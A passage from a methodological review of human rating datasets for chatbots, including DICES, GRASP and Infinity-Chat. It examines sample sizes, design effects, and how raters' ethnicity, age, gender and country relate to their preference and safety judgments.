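The public dataset is larger but less well suited to comparing countries. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. A data-labelling company recruited the raters in two waves in 2025. Each conversation opened with four answers from Llama 3.3 70B, three negatively correlated and one default.

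At least ten people judged each of 2,582 opening prompts. Ten votes give a margin of error of 31 points, so a single prompt can't reveal a difference between groups, but an average over hundreds of prompts can. The researchers had Llama generate only 1,146 prompts, all in English, so the 2,582 must include translations. They describe translating the prompts but not the answers, so the French and Hindi versions of a prompt may have come with different answers. The safest comparisons are between groups who judged the same version, such as younger and older Brazilians.

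Prompt confounding also returns after the opening turn, because participants wrote all the later prompts. They wrote some of the opening prompts too, so an analyst who wants to compare groups on identical answers should use only the opening turns of the shared prompts.

The sample is less representative than YouGov's. All participants needed some English to read the instructions, 69% of the Indian participants were men, and people over 55 often needed help over video call to use the software. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it on education.

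Some groups are still small, such as the roughly 39 French participants aged 55 or over. Participants could choose the default answer once per conversation, and the median participant in the whole dataset held 26 conversations. If each of the 39 also held 26, and the correlation between one person's choices was 0.1, their roughly 1,000 choices would be equivalent to about 290 independent ones. The margin of error on how often they chose the default would then be about six percentage points, and much wider for a particular topic.

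### Infinity-Chat: 25 judgments per answer

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected more judgments per item in *Artificial Hivemind*. Their Infinity-Chat dataset contains 26,070 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor. For 50 of the questions, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 pairwise judgments.

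The answers came from many models. The researchers sorted all the answers to a question into 15 clusters by similarity and took one from each. Like negatively correlated sampling, this gives raters meaningfully different answers to choose from. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

Jiang and colleagues collected demographic information about their raters, but the main paper analyses disagreement between individuals and reports no split by group. The raters were recruited through Prolific and all spoke English as their first language, so the data can't show differences between language groups. Comparisons by age or gender are possible in principle, but on a single pair, splitting 25 raters into groups of 12 and 13 gives a margin of error of about 39 points on the gap between the groups.

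Pooling the 500 pairs would be much more informative. An analyst could then check whether two raters from the same group agree more often than two from different groups, using the label-shuffling test to allow for chance. The test doesn't require ranking models, so it suits a dataset whose answers were chosen for variety.

The paper is better known for its claim that different models give very similar answers. It measures similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Two different models' answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random, regardless of question.

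Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too easy to beat, because any two answers to the same question have a lot in common. They find that some similarity remains after a stricter comparison, but much of the original effect comes from the shared question. They also find that prompting reliably makes answers more varied, which fits Zhang and colleagues' results. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

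A study that finds no difference between groups should report how often the responses it compared differed on points likely to divide those groups. Overall similarity is the wrong thing to measure for split win rates. Two condolence messages can be nearly identical except for one sentence about God, and that sentence may decide every vote. Messages with completely different wording can also give religious and secular readers nothing to disagree about.

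## DICES: safety ratings by age, ethnicity and country

In DICES, as in the five-country survey, raters saw the same material, so differences in prompts can't explain differences between groups. Raters marked the last reply in each chatbot conversation as safe, unsafe or unsure. They did not compare models, so DICES yields no win rates, but it does show whether groups apply different safety standards to the same conversations. Those standards could change which of two models ranks higher, depending on what each model gets wrong.

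### Conversations meant to go wrong

Aroyo and colleagues drew on about 8,000 conversations, each at most five turns long, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Many attempts failed. In an example given in *SimBench*, a test of how well language models imitate human answers, the chatbot ends with "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) discusses a more troubling example, in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait.

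The dataset has two parts. DICES-990 has 990 conversations, rated by 173 people in India and the United States. Each rater judged only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. DICES-350 has 350 other conversations, and 123 raters in the United States each judged all of them. About 22% of the conversations in DICES-350 concern race, 14% politics and 10% gender.

DICES-350 raters answered 16 safety questions about each reply: eight on harmful content, four on unfair bias, one each on misinformation and political affiliation, and two on other policy violations. DICES-990 raters answered 24 questions. A "yes" to any question makes the overall rating unsafe. By this rule, DICES-350 raters rated replies safe just over 60% of the time, unsafe 33% and unsure 6%.

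Google's safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they were stricter than the public. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said unsafe while most raters said safe. The reverse happened in 4%.

### The raters

| Group | DICES-990, all raters | DICES-350, all raters | DICES-350, after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 80 | 123 | 104 |
| Women | 88 | 62 | 57 |
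| Men | 82 | 61 | 47 |
| Gen Z | 31 | 56 | 49 |
| Millennial | 43 | 36 | 28 |
| Gen X or older | 43 | 31 | 27 |
| White | 27 | 30 | 25 |
| Black | 11 | 29 | 23 |
| Latine | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| Asian | 53 | 26 | 21 |
| Multiracial | 66 | 16 | 13 |

(The 66 "multiracial" raters in DICES-990 probably include people who gave no ethnicity, since Homan and colleagues count only 11 multiracial raters across both parts.)

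The researchers excluded 13 raters from DICES-990 and 19 from DICES-350 for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. According to Homan and colleagues, disagreeing with other raters unusually often could also trigger a manual check. In DICES-350, the exclusions removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women. If some of those men held sincere but unusual views, the remaining men will appear to agree with one another more than men really do.

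### Why 36,400 ratings are worth about 570

The 104 remaining raters of DICES-350 produced 36,400 overall ratings, or 582,400 answers to individual questions. Most of these add little new information because they come from the same 104 people. If the correlation between one person's ratings were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 349 × 0.1, or 35.9, and the 36,400 ratings would estimate an average about as precisely as 1,000 independent ratings.

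Homan and colleagues' analysis of both parts of DICES allows a better estimate of that correlation. Their model gives every rating a position on a hidden scale of how unsafe the reply seems. The position is the sum of the conversation's level, the rater's strictness and random noise. The rater answers "unsure" if the position passes one threshold and "unsafe" if it passes a higher one.

The noise has a standard deviation of 1. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores demographics, the standard deviation is 0.89 across conversations and 0.85 across raters, so ratings vary almost as much by rater as by conversation. (The paper reports the exponentials of these two numbers, 2.44 and 2.33.)

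Differences between raters account for 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.89² + 1²), or about 28%, of the variation on the hidden scale. Two ratings by the same person on different conversations therefore have a correlation of 0.28 on that scale, and about 0.18 once the scale is reduced to "unsafe" or "not unsafe". This gives a design effect of about 64, so the ratings are equivalent to 570 independent ones.

Put another way, the share of conversations that a rater calls unsafe varies from person to person with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A group's margin of error depends almost entirely on how many such people it contains:

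| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | Ratings | Equivalent independent ratings | 95% margin on the share rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 104 | 36,400 | 570 | ±4 points |
| Women | 57 | 19,950 | 313 | ±5 points |
| Gen X or older | 27 | 9,450 | 148 | ±8 points |
| Black raters | 23 | 8,050 | 126 | ±8 points |
| White men | 9 | 3,150 | 49 | ±13 points |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 1,400 | 22 | ±20 points |

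The smallest group in the table is four women, who gave 1,400 ratings. If those ratings were independent, the margin of error would be ±2.5 points. Because they aren't, the real margin is eight times as wide, or about ±20 points. That estimate uses the spread between raters in the whole pool. Estimating the spread from the four women alone would widen the margin to about ±32 points.

A difference in strictness would have to be about 11 points between men and women, or about 16 between Black and white raters, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Having the same people rate another 350 conversations would barely change these thresholds.

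### Which groups are stricter

To compare groups, Homan and colleagues combined the two parts of DICES (252 raters in total) and added terms for ethnicity, gender, age and education to their model. They call the results odds ratios, but the model is a probit, so a ratio of 3 doesn't mean three times the odds. The last column below converts the ratios into the share of replies that a college-educated man of average age would call unsafe in the first round of DICES-990.

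| Ethnicity | Raters | Reported ratio to white raters (95% interval) | Approximate share rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | 1 | 16% |
| East Asian | 24 | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) | 8% (5–13%) |
| Black | 30 | 1.14 (0.78–1.70) | 18% (13–26%) |
| Latine | 36 | 1.28 (0.89–1.86) | 20% (14–28%) |
| Indigenous | 10 | 2.27 (1.24–4.23) | 32% (20–47%) |
| South Asian | 46 | 3.08 (2.17–4.39) | 39% (31–48%) |

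South Asian raters were clearly stricter than white raters, and East Asian raters were more lenient. According to the paper's text, ethnicity alone makes no clear difference, but that conclusion comes from a more complicated model in which each ethnicity's main coefficient describes only one reference group (college-educated men in the first round). The simpler model in the table averages over men and women and is a better guide to the groups as a whole.

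Younger raters were stricter than older ones. By the same conversion, Gen Z raters would call about 21% of replies unsafe and those in Gen X or older about 12%. One passage in the paper states the opposite, but unsafe ratings fall with age in its coefficients, plot and discussion. The published interval for this effect looks about half as wide as it should be, given the number of raters and how much they vary, but an interval twice as wide would still exclude zero.

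Women were slightly stricter than men, at about 20% against 16%, but the interval for the ratio (0.98 to 1.59) includes no difference.

### India and the United States

The model has no term for country. The South Asian coefficient is the closest substitute for a country comparison, because most South Asian raters probably came from the Indian half of DICES-990. But that coefficient could reflect ethnicity, living in India, or how the annotation companies recruited raters there.

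Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) compare the two countries directly in their pilot study, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*. They had 96 people rate the 990 conversations, then repeated this four months later with a group of 96 that included 19 people from the first round. They measured how differently two people answered the 24 questions about the same conversation. Each answer becomes three yes-or-no entries (safe, unsafe and unsure), and the distance between two people is the share of the 72 entries that differ. Changing one answer alters two entries, which gives a distance of 0.028.

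Pairs of American raters had an average distance of 0.030, or about one different answer in 24, while pairs of Indian raters averaged 0.064, or a little over two. The distance measures how much raters disagree with each other, not directly how strict they are. But raters who almost never answer "unsafe" will agree on most questions, so the greater disagreement in India may partly reflect more frequent "unsafe" answers.

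The pilot also found that women agreed with each other more than men did (an average distance of 0.037, against 0.060 for men). There was almost no gap among Americans. Most of the overall difference came from Indian men, especially those hired through the smaller of the two annotation platforms, whose average distance was 0.123. That platform supplied only 12 Indian raters in the round reported, so a few men may explain much of the gap.

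Some disagreements did not reflect settled opinions. Of the 19 people who took part in both rounds, 11 changed at least ten of their answers about the same conversations, and one changed 3,199. Raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations. For those, the majority verdict of a typical panel of three to five people would depend almost entirely on chance.

### Ethnicity combined with gender

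Unlike HUMAINE's model, one version of Homan and colleagues' model includes interactions between characteristics. In that version, white women and South Asian women were stricter than men of the same ethnicity, while East Asian women were more lenient. Converted to shares as before, the estimates are about 24% for South Asian men, 39% for South Asian women, 17% for East Asian men and 10% for East Asian women.

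The East Asian result has better support than the South Asian one. The interaction ratio is 0.47 (interval 0.23 to 0.93) for East Asian raters and 1.56 (interval 0.87 to 2.83) for South Asian raters. The South Asian interval includes 1, so the extra strictness of South Asian women could be chance, although the paper's abstract presents both results as strong effects.

The number of interactions is another reason for caution. The version of the model that includes expert ratings of how harmful each conversation was has 56 interaction terms. Only three have 95% intervals that exclude zero, about as many as chance would produce. One of the three, a weaker effect of age among East Asian raters, is less likely to be due to chance.

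The paper also highlights an estimate that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.1 times as likely as white raters to call content unsafe. The interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, and the dataset has only ten Indigenous raters in total. Partial pooling across groups would have pulled such a coefficient strongly towards zero. The model pools information about individual raters and conversations, but it gives the demographic coefficients only weak priors.

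### GRASP: who agrees with whom

Strictness is only one way for groups to differ. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, instead ask whether members of a group agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In DICES-350, two unrelated answers would differ about 53% of the time, given how often raters chose safe, unsafe and unsure. Men and women gave different answers about 44% of the time, so agreement between them is low, with an alpha of 0.175.

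The same calculation can use pairs within a group or pairs that combine a member with an outsider. Dividing the first result by the second gives the group association index:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. Above 1, members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, perhaps because the category combines people who have little in common.

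Prabhakaran and colleagues test the index by shuffling the raters' demographic labels, as in the test for rank shifts, while keeping each rater's 350 ratings together.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index | Shuffling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | significant before correction only |
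| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | significant before correction only |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | significant before correction only |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | significant before correction only |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | significant before correction only |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.31 | not significant |

The four multiracial women have the most extreme index, but it is not significant, because random groups of four often produce values just as low.

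The index wasn't significant for age or gender alone. It also wasn't significant for white raters as a whole, because white men agreed with each other unusually often and white women unusually rarely. The nine white men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all raters.

The test counts how many random groups lie beyond the observed value, on whichever side that value falls, and treats the result as significant if fewer than 5% do. Since either side can qualify, the false-alarm rate is 10% rather than 5%. About two of the 20 groups should have a significant index by chance, but six do. Some association between ethnicity, gender and agreement is therefore likely, though one or two of the results marked "before correction only" may be false alarms.

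Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that researchers recruiting safety raters should put ethnicity and gender first and that age may be less crucial. This doesn't contradict the age difference that Homan and colleagues found. Young people can be stricter on average without agreeing with each other any more than they agree with their elders. A pool with too many young raters would still lower a chatbot's measured safety. (The age results also need checking, because *GRASP* lists 42 raters in the oldest group, while the dataset had only 31 before any exclusions.)

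### From stricter raters to a different ranking

Like a harsh rater, a group that is stricter about everything lowers every model's safety score without changing the order.

In this invented example, models A and B each give harmless replies 80% of the time. A's harmful replies are mostly racist remarks, and B's are mostly bad medical advice.

| Kind of reply | Share of A's replies | Share of B's replies | Group 1 calls it unsafe | Group 2 | Group 3 |
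|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80% | 80% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Racist remark | 15% | 5% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Bad medical advice | 5% | 15% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

Group 1 rates 17% of A's replies and 19% of B's as unsafe. Group 2 is stricter about everything by ten percentage points, so it rates 27% and 29% as unsafe, and A is still ahead. Group 3 agrees with group 1 except about racism. It rates 23% of A's replies and 21% of B's as unsafe, which puts B ahead.

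The gap between the models depends on only two numbers. A produces 10 percentage points more racist remarks and B produces 10 points more bad medical advice, so

A's unsafe share − B's unsafe share = 10% × (share of racist remarks called unsafe − share of bad medical advice called unsafe)

A group prefers B if it objects more often to racist remarks than to bad medical advice, however strict it is overall.

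But a group that is stricter about everything rarely differs from other groups by the same number of percentage points on every reply. The difference shows mostly on borderline replies, because nearly everyone already objects to the worst ones. On Homan and colleagues' hidden scale, a shift as large as the one between white and South Asian raters would raise the share of "unsafe" ratings from 1% to 7% for a harmless reply, from 20% to 50% for a borderline one, and from 90% to 98% for an extreme one.

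Suppose 10% of model C's replies are extreme, 30% of model D's are borderline, and all the others are harmless. The lenient group calls 10% of C's replies and 7% of D's unsafe, while the strict group calls 16% of C's and 20% of D's unsafe. The order reverses because the strict group applies a lower threshold and D has many more replies near it, not because the group especially objects to anything D does. Differences in strictness like those in DICES could therefore reverse the ranking of a model with a few severe failures and a model with many mild ones.

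### Do groups object to different things?

DICES contains better evidence on this than its margins for overall strictness suggest. Each rater judged both mild and severe conversations, so comparing the two cancels out the rater's personal strictness.

Homan and colleagues fitted one version of their model in which the effect of severity, as rated by experts, could differ between ethnic groups. A ratio above 1 means that a group's unsafe ratings rise faster with severity than those of white raters. The ratio is 0.99 for Black raters (0.87 to 1.12), 1.04 for East Asian raters (0.90 to 1.20), 1.09 for South Asian raters (0.96 to 1.24) and 1.15 for Latine raters (0.90 to 1.46). The interval for Black raters allows a difference of only about four percentage points between Black and white raters in how much their unsafe ratings rise from benign to extreme conversations. The corresponding margin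 for overall strictness is about nine points.

Indigenous raters are the only group whose interval excludes 1, with an estimate of 1.25 (1.03 to 1.53). The estimated share of conversations they call unsafe rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, a rise of 33 points compared with 11 for white raters. The group has only ten raters, so the result is not yet dependable, but it is a reason to recruit more Indigenous people.

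Another version of the model compares ratings of DICES-350, which contains more harmful conversations, with ratings from the first round of DICES-990. It seems to show much larger differences. South Asian raters' unsafe ratings rose far more than white raters' did, with a ratio of 3.3 (1.7 to 6.4). The paper suggests that people of colour may be more sensitive to harmful content. But the South Asian raters of DICES-350 all lived in the United States, while many of those in DICES-990 lived in India, so the two groups were largely different people. Measuring severity directly reduces the ratio to 1.09.

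Conversations differ in topic as well as severity, and groups may well disagree about particular topics. In the "lynching tree" conversation, 16 of 23 Black raters (70%) and nine of 25 white raters (36%) called the reply unsafe. Older raters were also stricter than the youngest here, the reverse of the general pattern. The gap between Black and white raters is 34 points, with a margin of error of about 27. The authors chose this conversation as an illustration, and up to five gaps of that size could arise by chance among 350 conversations. But this one concerns racist violence, so a real difference is more plausible than in a conversation picked only for the size of its gap.

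Homan and colleagues describe a model term that would let the effect of ethnicity vary between conversations, but none of their reported models includes it. It would be the most useful addition for model comparison. An analyst could also choose a topic in advance, such as race, and test whether the gap between two groups is wider on that topic than on others.

### Scoring model judges against each group

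Developers increasingly use language models as safety judges, and DICES lets researchers score these judges separately against each group of people. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) test whether a model could replace one human rater. They repeatedly draw three human ratings for each conversation, calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, and then recalculate it after replacing one rating with the model's. The model passes if agreement falls by no more than 10% of the human disagreement, with an allowance for sampling error.

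The human panels had an alpha of 0.20 on 300 conversations from DICES-350, so the largest acceptable fall was 0.08 (0.1 × 0.80). Google's small open model Gemma-3-12B did best of the 11 judges, at 0.22. Two versions of GPT-5.6 and one of Qwen3 followed at 0.16, and Gemini-3.7 Flash came last at 0.06.

Four judges passed with the whole pool of raters. When the researchers repeated the test in 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latine raters. The overall test can miss such failures because a majority can dominate the pool. In the paper's simulations of this case, a judge that shared the majority's views usually passed, while one that shared a minority's views rarely did.

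Latine raters agree with each other more than most groups do, which makes the test harder for a judge to pass among them. With the alphas from *GRASP*, a panel that includes the model must stay above about 0.14 for Latine raters but only 0.06 for white raters. A judge that agreed equally with both groups could therefore pass among white raters and fail among Latine raters, so failing among Latine raters doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is furthest from their views.

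The test also resamples conversations but not raters, so its results for Latine people describe the roughly 22 who took part and understate the uncertainty about other Latine people.

These results don't show that the ranking of the judges changes between groups. Gemma-3-12B led overall and was the only judge to pass everywhere, which would also happen if every group ranked the judges identically. To test for a change, an analyst would compare the judges' scores within each group and resample the raters.

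Other research gives no clear sign of a change either. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) cites a study by Movva and colleagues in which GPT-4's ratings of DICES conversations did not clearly align with those of any gender or ethnic group. The paper itself found that models agreed more with white raters than with Black raters on several datasets of offensive language. If all models share that tendency, it lowers their agreement with Black raters without changing their ranking.

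*SimBench* (2025) uses DICES-990 to test whether models can predict people's answers, and records each rater's country, age, gender and education. Each question has about 72 answers. Dividing them by country and gender leaves roughly 18 per group, so the share who answer "unsafe" has a margin of error of up to 23 points on a single question. Averages over many questions vary less, but they still depend on the same 173 raters.

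*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) also builds on DICES and recruits no new raters, so it can't enlarge the groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) applies a similar idea to generated images, using its own dataset, DIVE. It prompts a separate model judge to represent each of 30 demographic combinations, such as Asian women of Generation X. Splitting the DICES-350 raters into 30 groups, by two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities, would leave an average of three or four people in each.
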